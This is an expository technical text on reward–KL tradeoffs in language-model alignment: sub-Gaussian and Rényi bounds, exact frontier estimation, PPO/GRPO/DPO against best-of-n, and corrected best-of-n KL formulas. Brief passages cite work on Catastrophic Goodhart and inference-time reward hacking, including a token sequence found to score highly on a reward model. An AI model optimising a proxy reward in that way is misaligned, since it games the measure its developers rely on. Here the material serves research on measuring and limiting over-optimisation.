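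Every policy within a KL budget of Δ therefore gains at most √(2σ²Δ) in reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applied this bound to alignment and used it to interpret the experimental curves. Mroueh and Nitsure (2025) published a later version under the same title.

The bound is a transportation inequality. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (2015) explains the name with a pile of sand that must be moved into a new shape. The inequality bounds the least effort needed to move the sand in terms of a divergence between the two shapes. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) credits Bobkov and Götze with proving that such inequalities are equivalent to conditions on tails. The version that Mroueh uses is also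 an equivalence. If the square-root bound with a given σ holds for every policy, then the reward's moment generating function must satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition for all positive s. So if the reward's upper tail under the base policy violates that condition, some policy exceeds the bound.

### When rewards are normal

Suppose the rewards of the base policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting reweights the density at reward r in proportion to exp(r/λ), which raises the mean by 1/λ and leaves the variance unchanged. The gain is therefore 1/λ, and the KL divergence is 1/(2λ²).

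With a budget of 2 nats, λ is 0.5 and the tilted policy's average reward is 2.0, which is higher than the reward of about 98% of the base policy's responses. This average equals the bound, √(2 × 1 × 2) = 2.0. Raising the budget to 8 nats doubles the gain to 4.0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive the square-root law as an equality for normal rewards. Because the law holds at every divergence in this case, a plot of reward gain against the square root of the KL divergence can be straight over a wide range even when the policy has changed substantially.

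Some statements of the bound omit the factor of 2, but the bound fails without it. At 2 nats, √(σ²·KL) would be 1.41, and the tilted policy gains more reward than that.

### Bounded and skewed rewards

If all rewards lie within an interval of length R, the gain is at most R times the total variation between the policies, because moving a unit of probability from one response to another can't gain more than R. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

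reward gain ≤ R · √(KL(π‖π₀)/2)

Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound, since it shows that any reward confined to an interval of length R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, which can be substituted into the general bound. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) notes that the lemma is equivalent to Pinsker's inequality with its best constant. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic, since most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no built-in limit. Even where a limit exists, it may be too far from typical rewards for the bound to be of much use.

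In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, the bound at 0.368 nats is 0.429 and the gain is 0.4. The gain can never exceed 0.5, but the bound keeps rising and reaches 1.0 at 2 nats.

σ is easy to misjudge when the reward is skewed. For the right-or-wrong reward from earlier, with a base policy that is correct 1% of the time, the standard deviation is just under 0.1. Tilting the policy until it succeeds half the time raises the expected reward by 0.49 at a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. Using the standard deviation as σ would give a supposed limit of 0.18, well below the actual gain. Hoeffding's value of σ = 0.5 gives a valid but loose limit of 0.90. The smallest valid σ for this reward is about 0.327, which lowers the limit to 0.59. With that σ, the bound equals the gain when the tilted policy succeeds 99% of the time and exceeds it at every other positive divergence.

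The standard deviation alone gives an accurate estimate of the maximum gain only for very small budgets. Here the estimate is already too low at 0.01 nats because it ignores skewness. Lam's first term, which uses only the standard deviation, gives a gain of 0.0141. Adding the second term, which corrects for skewness, gives 0.0173, close to the true maximum of 0.0170.

### Heavier tails allow larger gains

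If a set of responses has a small probability p under the base model, making the policy almost always choose from that set requires a KL divergence of about log(1/p). When rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, rewards more than x above the mean have a probability of roughly exp(−x²/(2σ²)), so reaching them requires about x²/(2σ²) nats. The reachable gain over the mean is therefore about σ·√(2·KL). If the tail probability instead falls like exp(−x/c), the required KL is about x/c, and the reachable gain grows in proportion to KL.

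Sub-gamma rewards cover the range between these cases. Their log moment generating function is at most s²σ²/(2(1 − cs)) for s between 0 and 1/c, where c describes how slowly the tail decays. The same proof then gives

reward gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π₀)) + c · KL(π‖π₀)

The square-root term dominates at small divergences and the linear term at large ones. An exponential distribution with variance 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1 and c = 1. Tilting it to a divergence of 2 nats raises the mean reward by 3.51, compared with 2.0 for a normal distribution of the same variance. At 10 nats, the gains are 12.6 and 4.5.

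| Reward under the base policy | Upper bound at 2 nats | Largest gain at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Exponential, variance 1 | 4.00 | 3.51 |

With still heavier tails, a KL budget doesn't limit expected reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail decays more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve any expected reward, however high, at any positive KL divergence, however small. For example, suppose that rewards under the base policy exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Rewards over one million then have probability 10⁻¹² and average two million. Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ increases expected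 reward by about 20 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can behave as if they were over the range that matters. To check, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. When they scored sequences of random tokens, the result was ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

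The normal-looking sample supports the bound only over a limited range of divergences. The best of 16,000 draws from a normal distribution is usually about four standard deviations above the mean, and the tilted policy's average reward reaches that level at about 8 nats. Beyond that, the bound depends on responses too rare to have appeared in the sample. At 50 nats, it depends on rewards ten standard deviations above the mean, which a normal distribution produces about once in 10²³ draws.

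### Using the aligned policy's tails

The square-root bound uses the tails of the reward only under the base policy. If the reward is also sub-Gaussian under the aligned policy, with parameter σ_π, then Mroueh proves that for any α between 0 and 1

reward gain ≤ √( 2 · ((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²) · D_α(π‖π₀)/α )

where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. The proof follows the earlier one, but starts from a variational formula for the Rényi divergence that contains a moment generating function for each policy. As α approaches 1, the result becomes the original bound. As α approaches 0, D_α/α approaches the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which gives

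reward gain ≤ √(2σ_π² · KL(π₀‖π))

Both limits are valid, so we can always use the smaller one. In the example where tilting raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, σ_π is 0.5 and KL(π₀‖π) is 0.637 nats. The true gain is 0.49, the first limit is 0.59, and the second is slightly tighter at 0.56.

The improvement can be much larger when a policy's divergence adds little reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model. A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base model has a divergence of 13.35 nats, but its expected reward is only about 0.026 higher than the base model's. If σ were 1 under both policies, the original bound would limit the gain to 5.2. The policy still gives every ordinary response nearly as often as the base model does, so the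 divergence in the other direction is only 0.01 nats, which lowers the limit to 0.14.

The Rényi result rules out meeting the √KL bound only for some combinations of tails, although Mroueh describes it as showing that the bound can't be met. In the normal example, σ_π equals σ and D_α/α is 2 for every α, so all the bounds equal 2.0 and the tilted policy meets them.

Replacing the KL budget with a Rényi budget of order α below 1 can't lower the optimal reward at the same numerical budget. D_α is never larger than KL when α is below 1, so every policy that satisfies the KL budget also satisfies the Rényi one. With unbounded rewards, the Rényi budget may not limit the reward at all, because a policy can put 1% of its probability on ever higher rewards while D_α stays small. Mroueh also suggests that the replacement may lower the attainable reward, and cites experiments with related divergences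 in which reward did fall. Those lower rewards must have another cause, such as a difference in the effective strength of the penalty or in how well training worked.

### What a finite sample can show

The bounds so far concern expected rewards, whereas a developer sees averages over a limited number of responses. For the tilted policy with λ < 1, Mroueh considers m independent responses from each policy and chooses a margin t > 0. The difference between the two sample averages is then at most

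√(2σ² · KL(π_λ‖π₀)) + λ · (D_{1/λ}(π_λ‖π₀) − KL(π_λ‖π₀)) + 2t

with probability at least

1 − exp(−mt²/(2σ²)) − exp(−m(1/λ − 1)t)

The square root is the familiar bound on the expected gain. The middle term is needed because the bound assumes nothing about the reward's tails under the tilted policy. It compares the Rényi divergence of order 1/λ with KL, and is never negative because Rényi divergence increases with its order. The final 2t allows the base policy's average to be too low by t and the tilted policy's to be too high by t. The two exponentials bound the probabilities that these errors exceed t, and both shrink as m grows.

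In the normal example, with variance 1 and λ = 0.5, the expected gain is 2 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4 nats, so the middle term is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1. With 100 responses from each policy and t = 0.3, the theorem bounds the observed difference by 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6 with a probability of about 99%. The observed difference would in fact almost always lie between 1.6 and 2.4. Drawing more responses allows a smaller t, but the middle term stays at 1.

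Much of this slack comes from the choice of units. Dividing every reward by a constant divides λ by the same constant and leaves the tilted policy unchanged, but it changes the order of the Rényi divergence in the theorem. If we divide the rewards by 0.55 before applying the theorem, the order falls from 2 to 1.1. In the original units, the resulting limit is 2.7, with a probability of about 98%. A developer can also always satisfy the condition λ < 1 by rescaling the rewards.

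### Can a better algorithm break the bound?

Mroueh writes that under sub-Gaussian tails the barrier "can not be broken with a better algorithm". The proof supports this because it does not depend on the method used to obtain the policy. But the claim assumes a fixed base policy and a fixed reward, with distance measured by KL. Changing the base policy or the reward can change σ.

Some of these changes don't improve the responses. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, only multiplies σ and the attainable gain by ten. Switching to a base policy with more varied rewards is a more substantial change. Suppose one base model's rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another's are normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2. At 2 nats, the first can reach an average reward of 2.0 and the second can reach 3.5. At budgets below 0.125 nats, the first is still ahead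 because its mean is higher. Mroueh goes further and proposes looking for a base model whose rewards have sub-gamma tails, which would add the linear term to the upper bound. But 2 nats from one base model are not equivalent to 2 nats from another, because each budget limits how far the policy can move from a different model's behaviour.

Resetting the base policy partway through training doesn't get around the bound. In the normal example, a first round of 2 nats raises the average reward to 2.0, and a second round of 2 nats, measured from the aligned policy as the new base, raises it to 4.0. The final policy is 8 nats from the original base, not 4, and the original bound at 8 nats is also 4.0. Gao and colleagues assumed in their analysis of repeated training that √KL, rather than KL, adds up across rounds, as it does in this example.

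The relevant σ also describes variation among responses to the same prompt. Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, but average −3 on half of the prompts and 3 on the rest. A developer who pooled all the rewards would find a standard deviation of about 3.2 and might expect a ceiling of 6.3 at 2 nats. If rewards on each prompt are normal, the true ceiling is 2.0, because changing the policy changes the responses but not the prompts. When σ varies by prompt, the bound still holds for the average gain at a given average KL if σ² is replaced by its average over prompts.

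Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that the bound gives only a ceiling and applies only to sub-Gaussian rewards. They replace it with an exact formula for the optimal gain that does not require σ. In their experiments, the training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of the best attainable reward at every divergence tested. Better training could therefore raise reward considerably without changing the base policy, the reward function or the KL budget.

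## The exact reward–KL frontier and how to measure it

Monteiro Paes and colleagues express the gain of a tilted policy through its KL divergence from the base policy in both directions:

E_{π_λ}[r(y)] − E_{π₀}[r(y)] = λ · [ KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_λ) ]

Statisticians call the sum in brackets the Jeffreys divergence. The proof starts from the earlier expression for the reward, r(y) = λ · log(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + λ · log Z. Averaging it over responses from π_λ gives λ · KL(π_λ‖π₀) + λ · log Z. Averaging it over responses from π₀ gives −λ · KL(π₀‖π_λ) + λ · log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the log Z terms and leaves the formula. The result holds for any reward distribution for which these averages are finite.

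In the example with two equally likely responses, the divergences at λ = 0.455 are 0.368 and 0.511 nats. Their sum multiplied by λ is 0.400, which is the rise in expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

### How the formula relates to the square-root law

When rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ. Substituting λ = σ/√(2 · KL(π_λ‖π₀)) gives a gain of √(2σ² · KL(π_λ‖π₀)), as before.

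The formula also shows how other rewards depart from the square root. The slope of the frontier is λ, so a 1% increase in the KL budget raises the gain by about λ · KL(π_λ‖π₀)/gain per cent. Substituting the formula for the gain turns this ratio into

KL(π_λ‖π₀) / [ KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_λ) ]

If the two divergences are equal all along the frontier, the ratio is always one half and the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of KL. In the two-response example, the ratio is 0.42 at 0.368 nats, so the gain is growing more slowly than a square root. For a base policy that is correct 1% of the time and a tilted policy that is correct half the time, the divergences are 1.61 and 0.64 nats, so the ratio is 0.72 and the gain is growing faster than a square root.

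The upper bound √(2σ² · KL) still holds for any sub-Gaussian reward. It can be computed from the KL budget and σ alone, whereas the exact formula needs λ and both divergences, which depend on the whole distribution of rewards.

### A formula that needs only the base policy

A developer who has not yet aligned a model can't draw responses from π_λ to measure the divergences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base policy:

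reward gain = Cov_{π₀}( r(y), exp(r(y)/λ)/Z )

The second quantity is the density ratio π_λ(y)/π₀(y), whose average under π₀ is 1. Multiplying the reward by this ratio and averaging over base responses gives the expected reward under π_λ. The covariance of the reward and the ratio under π₀ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which equals E_{π_λ}[r(y)] − E_{π₀}[r(y)]. In the three-outcome example at λ = 1, the density ratios are 2.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and their covariance with the rewards is 0.432, the gain in the earlier table.

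Putting a different reward in the first position gives the change in that reward when the policy optimises r. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this version to study proxy rewards and ensembles of reward models.

### Estimating the frontier from samples

The covariance leads to a simple procedure for one prompt:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them, which gives rewards r₁, …, r_n.
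2. Choose λ and give response i the weight w_i = exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ).
3. Estimate the gain as the weighted average reward, Σ_i w_i r_i, minus the plain average.
4. Estimate the KL divergence as the weighted average reward divided by λ, minus log( (1/n) · Σ_i exp(r_i/λ) ).

Repeating steps 2 to 4 with other values of λ traces the frontier from the same responses. Averaging both estimates over prompts at each λ gives the frontier for an averaged budget. (The definition in the paper's main text swaps the optimised and measured rewards in one term. The appendix has the correct version, and the frontier is unaffected because the two rewards are then the same.)

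Suppose four responses have rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2. At λ = 1 the exponentials are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 13.83, so the weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.53. The weighted average reward is 1.462 and the plain average is 1, so the estimated gain is 0.462. The estimated divergence is 1.462 − log(13.83/4) = 0.222 nats.

| Penalty strength λ | Weight on the best response | Estimated gain | Estimated KL (nats) |
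|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.462 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.762 | 0.656 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 0.964 | 1.206 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.386 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values, with errors that shrink as 1/√n, and derive their variances. For normal rewards with variance 1, their formula gives the estimated gain a variance of about (e^(2·KL) · (2·KL + 1) − 1)/n. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 0.07 at 0.5 nats, where the true gain is 1, and 0.52 at 2 nats, where the true gain is 2. Averaging over many prompts reduces this error. In their experiments, the estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but took longer to settle when λ was small.

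### Training methods and best-of-n against the estimate

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the frontier on two tasks, summarization and safety. For summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, they used a base policy and a reward model both fine-tuned from Pythia-1B, a small open model. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, as the base policy and took prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful responses. They trained the safety reward model on a separate set of human comparisons. On each task they drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10.

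They compared the frontier with best-of-n for n up to 10,000 and with three training methods: DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares each response with a group of others to the same prompt. The table gives the highest gain each method reached within the KL range of the estimated frontier.

| Method | Safety (up to 9.14 nats) | Summaries (up to 7.96 nats) |
|---|---|---|
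| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-n reached at least 98% of the frontier's highest gain on both tasks. GRPO reached 77% on safety and 73% on summaries, and DPO reached 61% and 56%. Some training runs stopped diverging from the base model well before the end of the KL range, so these percentages don't compare policies at equal KL. The plotted curves show that the three training methods were also substantially below the frontier at equal KL throughout.

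The results for the training methods come from a sweep of 92 runs with different penalty strengths, learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. On safety, all 13 GRPO runs had highest gains between 1.89 and 2.12, so the settings in the sweep made little difference to GRPO. PPO was much more sensitive to them, with highest gains from 0.92 to 2.08. On summaries, the team excluded the two PPO runs with the highest gains, 0.214 and 0.212, because their curves were too noisy. Even with those runs included, PPO would reach only 55% of the frontier's highest gain.

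The sweep is less conclusive for DPO. Its best safety run used the smallest penalty strength and the smallest learning rate in the grid, and its best summarisation run used the largest of both. Better settings may therefore lie outside the grid. DPO also did not use the reward model that scored it, so part of its shortfall may come from differences between that model and the human comparisons.

### The ceiling on measured KL

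The procedure cannot measure arbitrarily large divergences. Taking the logarithm of the weights in step 2 and substituting it into step 4 shows that the KL estimate equals

log n − H(w), where H(w) = −Σ_i w_i · log w_i

The entropy of the weights, H(w), is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed log n. This limit is 9.21 nats for 10,000 responses. In the four-response example it is log 4 = 1.386, the value in the last row. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies the estimator in this form and bounds how far its average can exceed the true divergence.

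The procedure in effect replaces the base policy with one that picks uniformly from the n sampled responses, then computes that policy's exact frontier. As λ shrinks, the estimated reward approaches the highest reward in the sample, even if the base policy could produce better responses with more draws.

The safety experiment came very close to this limit. Its frontier ends at 9.14 nats, where the average entropy of the weights is 0.07 nats, as if each prompt's weight were spread evenly over 1.07 responses. The final gain of 2.764 therefore comes almost entirely from the best of 10,000 responses. Best-of-n with n close to 10,000 measures the same thing, so the two results had to nearly agree. On summaries, the frontier ends at 7.96 nats, which corresponds to about 3.5 responses per prompt.

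The true frontier is known for normally distributed rewards, so they show how much this can hide. If the rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, the best of 10,000 responses has an average reward of 3.85. For continuous rewards, the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | True frontier at that KL | Share of the tilted policy above 3.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
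| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 58% |

Best-of-10,000 falls 0.20 short of the true frontier at 8.21 nats. A frontier estimated from 10,000 responses would not show this shortfall, because its average reward at any λ can't exceed the highest reward in the sample, which is 3.85 in a typical sample. More than half of the tilted policy's probability at 8.21 nats lies above that reward. At n = 100 the true shortfall is 0.18, but a sample of 10,000 responses covers most of the rewards the tilted policy produces there, so the estimate could show much of the shortfall.

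Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked their frontier by recomputing it with fewer responses. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly overlap over most of the KL range, which supports the estimate at moderate divergences. But the 1,000-response curve can't extend beyond 6.9 nats, so the check doesn't cover the highest part of the range. The bootstrap confidence bands don't check that part either, because resampling the scores can't produce a reward higher than the highest one already drawn.

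The evidence that best-of-n is close to optimal is therefore good up to about 4 or 5 nats, or a few hundred samples, and weak above 7. The true gap at high KL may still be small. If safety rewards level off near a maximum, 10,000 responses may include some that are nearly as good as possible. Drawing 100,000 responses for a few prompts would test this. The average best reward would rise from 3.85 to 4.38 if rewards were normally distributed, but would barely change if they had levelled off.

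The same error strengthens the conclusion about the training methods. The true frontier at a budget Δ is the smallest value over λ of λΔ + λ · log Z, minus the base policy's average reward. An estimate of log Z from samples is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, and minimising over λ can only lower the result further. The estimated frontier at a given KL budget is therefore too low on average, so the true shortfalls of PPO, GRPO and DPO are probably larger than the plotted ones. The KL of the trained policies also has to be estimated from samples, which adds another source of error. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) studies this estimation problem.

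### Why training falls short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of the training methods. They suggest, without testing either cause, that training draws far fewer responses per prompt than best-of-n does at large n, and that the rewards may be poorly calibrated. They cite earlier work in which explicitly calibrating the reward closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Too little training may also be a cause. In the 2019 sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, longer training closed most of a similar gap, which suggests that the limitation is not inherent in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

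GRPO also has a more specific problem, since its updates do not aim at the tilted policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analysed the policies at which the algorithm settles, ignoring the clipping step that limits each update. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which makes the effective λ differ between prompts. In addition, the gradient of its penalty behaves like that of KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀). For large groups, setting the total gradient to zero gives

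π(y)/π₀(y) = 1 / ( 1 − (r(y) − E_π[r]) / (λ · SD_π[r]) )

where SD_π[r] is the standard deviation of the reward under π. The density ratio rises with reward, but not exponentially.

With right-or-wrong rewards, this difference in shape does not reduce the gain on a single prompt, because any policy that multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another is a tilt for some λ. With more than two reward levels, GRPO's stationary policy falls below the frontier. In the three-outcome example, it gains 0.427 at 0.221 nats, slightly less than the optimal 0.432. The difference is larger if the base policy gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%. At 3.5 nats, GRPO's stationary policy then gains 0.92 and the tilted policy gains 0.99. The shape of the penalty may account for part of GRPO's shortfall, though the loss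 in both examples is much smaller than the quarter seen in the experiments.

### Other evidence on the size of the gap

Reward–KL curves that only rank training methods can still show the minimum by which some of them fall short of the frontier. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) introduces DAR, which replaces the fixed base policy in the training target with a mixture of the base and current policies. In fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on three datasets, DAR earned higher rewards at lower KL than the other online methods tested. Since no policy can exceed the frontier, those methods must have been below it by at least the difference in reward. By contrast, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* found nearly identical curves for its own algorithm and PPO on summaries and dialogue. That result gives no minimum shortfall, and both algorithms could be equally far from the frontier.

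*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compared best-of-n with exponential tilting on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. It studied how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, and the same curve fitted both methods almost equally well. This agrees with the finding that best-of-n is close to the tilt, but it isn't an independent test at high KL, because both calculations used the same kind of finite pool of responses for each prompt. As optimisation increases, both methods end up choosing the response with the highest proxy reward in the pool.

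*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a bound that avoids the problem of finite pools. The KL divergence of best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n with a random n, exceeds the tilted policy's by at most 0.007 nats at equal expected reward. Best-of-Poisson uses only the ranking of responses, so the bound can't hold for every reward scale. It applies to rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as percentile ranks, and does not establish that best-of-n is equally close for a reward model's raw scores.

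A developer can also measure a trained policy's shortfall without plotting a frontier. By the identity behind the tilted policy, the shortfall on the penalised objective is λ · KL(π‖π_λ), which equals λ · log Z minus the policy's score on that objective. Estimating log Z is difficult because a simple sample average underestimates it, which makes the policy look closer to optimal than it is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) presents a sampling method that gives lower and upper bounds on log Z, which tighten with more samples. For targets where the upper bound is available, the two bounds limit the shortfall from both sides.

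## How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Best-of-n came closer to the estimated frontier than any of the training methods, but to plot it alongside them we need its KL divergence from the base policy. A trained policy is a network that assigns a probability to every response, so developers can estimate its divergence by averaging the log density ratio over samples. Best-of-n only selects among the base policy's responses and doesn't output probabilities, but we can use the selection rule to calculate its divergence, which depends almost entirely on n.

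### The distribution of the winning response

Suppose the reward is continuous, so that two responses never tie. Let u be a response's quantile, meaning the probability that a fresh response from the base policy has a lower reward. For base responses, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·u^(n−1). Writing π⁽ⁿ⁾ for the best-of-n policy, the density ratio is therefore

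π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) / π₀(y) = n·u^(n−1)

With n = 4, a response of median reward is half as likely as under the base policy, one at the 90th percentile is 2.9 times as likely, and the very best responses are close to four times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the ratio of the two probabilities never exceeds n. If the base policy produces some kind of response one time in a million, best-of-100 produces it at most one time in 10,000.

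*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses the same density to calculate the expected reward of best-of-n. If Q(u) is the reward at quantile u, the expected reward is the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1.

The best-of-n policy depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so squaring a positive reward or taking its logarithm does not change the policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy for a different reward, log u, at λ = 1/(n−1).

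### The KL formula

The KL divergence is the average log density ratio over winners:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π₀) = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n−1)·E[log u]

For the winner, −log u exceeds t with probability e^(−nt), so it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Substituting −1/n for E[log u] gives the formula used earlier for normally distributed rewards:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π₀) = log n − (n−1)/n

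The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. For large n, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. The smallest possible step, from one draw to two, adds 0.193 nats. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) tested forecasts of human-rated quality only at smaller divergences, up to 0.10 nats, in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*.

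Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-n, then apply best-of-n to the new model and repeat. If the imitation is perfect, two rounds with n = 4 are equivalent to best-of-16, which is 1.84 nats from the original base model. As with the repeated training described earlier, this distance is more than the sum of the two rounds, which are 0.64 nats each.

### An upper bound mistaken for an equality

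Stiennon and colleagues used this formula in 2020, as did Gao and colleagues in their 2022 scaling experiments and several other groups. They treated it as exact, although its derivation assumes a continuum of responses and a language model has finitely many. Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that the formula is only an upper bound (final version published at ICML 2025).

Their counterexample is the model from earlier with two equally likely responses, which works like a fair coin. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, so its probability is 2⁻ⁿ, and the true divergence is

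KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π₀) = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p)

This never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693, while the formula grows without limit. Once best-of-n almost always returns the good response, more draws can't change the policy much.

Beirami and colleagues also built a model with five responses. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The table compares the two models with the formula.

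| n | Formula (nats) | Fair coin | Five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 5.67 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 0.69 | 9.21 |

In the five-response model, the KL divergence from the base model plateaus near log 4 ≈ 1.39, where best-of-n almost always returns the second-best response. It rises again once n is large enough for the rare best response to start appearing.

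To see why the formula is always an upper bound, arrange the responses in order of reward along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. Picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose segment contains it is the same as sampling from the base policy. Picking n points and using the rightmost is the same as best-of-n. If y's segment runs from a to b, then

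π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = bⁿ − aⁿ

In the earlier three-outcome example, the base probabilities in increasing order of reward are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Best-of-4 changes them to 0.0081, 0.4015 and 0.5904. The divergence is 0.522 nats, while the formula gives 0.636.

The formula gives the exact divergence of the rightmost point from a uniform one. By the chain rule, this equals the divergence between the responses plus the average divergence of the point's position within its segment. That position doesn't affect which response the user receives, so the second term, which is never negative, is the gap between the formula and the true KL.

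Beirami and colleagues conclude that earlier plots using the formula were conservative. The plotted rewards were correct and the true divergences were no larger than the plotted ones, so best-of-n was at least as efficient as the plots showed. Later papers such as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treat the formula as an upper bound.

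### When the gap is large

If no response has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most

2n(n−1)δ

A tighter bound replaces δ with Σ_y π₀(y)², the probability that two independent draws are identical. It equals four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. For 100 draws and δ = 10⁻⁶, the gap is at most 0.02 nats.

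For 1,000 draws at the same δ, the bound is 2.0 nats, which is too loose to be very useful. The true gap can be far smaller. With L equally likely responses and n well below L, it is approximately n²/(24L²), or about 0.00000004 nats for 1,000 draws from a million responses. In numerical tests on uniform models with between 10 and 10,000 responses, Beirami and colleagues found that the KL levels off when n is near L. For these uniform models, the gap is small when nδ is small, which is a weaker requirement than the small n²δ in the theorem.

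The gap is large when the best response is fairly common. Let ε be its probability under the base policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap grows at least like log(nε) as n increases, because the formula keeps growing like log n while the true KL can't exceed log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives the best response.

For example, suppose a chat model answers a harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal 10% of the time, and the reward model scores this refusal highest. The divergence stays below 2.30 nats however many responses the developer draws. At n = 1,000, the formula overstates the divergence by 3.6 nats.

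Tied rewards have the same effect, because a group of tied responses acts as one long segment when the choice among them is random. Choi and colleagues note that ties for the highest reward cap the KL divergence. If a reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the base policy is correct 1% of the time, best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time. Its divergence is 2.27 nats, while the formula gives 3.62, and no value of n can raise it above 4.61, even if every individual answer is extremely rare. The formula is therefore unreliable for right-or-wrong rewards, even when responses are long.

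### Estimating the true divergence

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base probability ε of the response that best-of-n actually returns. This costs almost nothing to obtain, since the base model calculates the response's token probabilities while generating it. The estimate is

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log( (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε )

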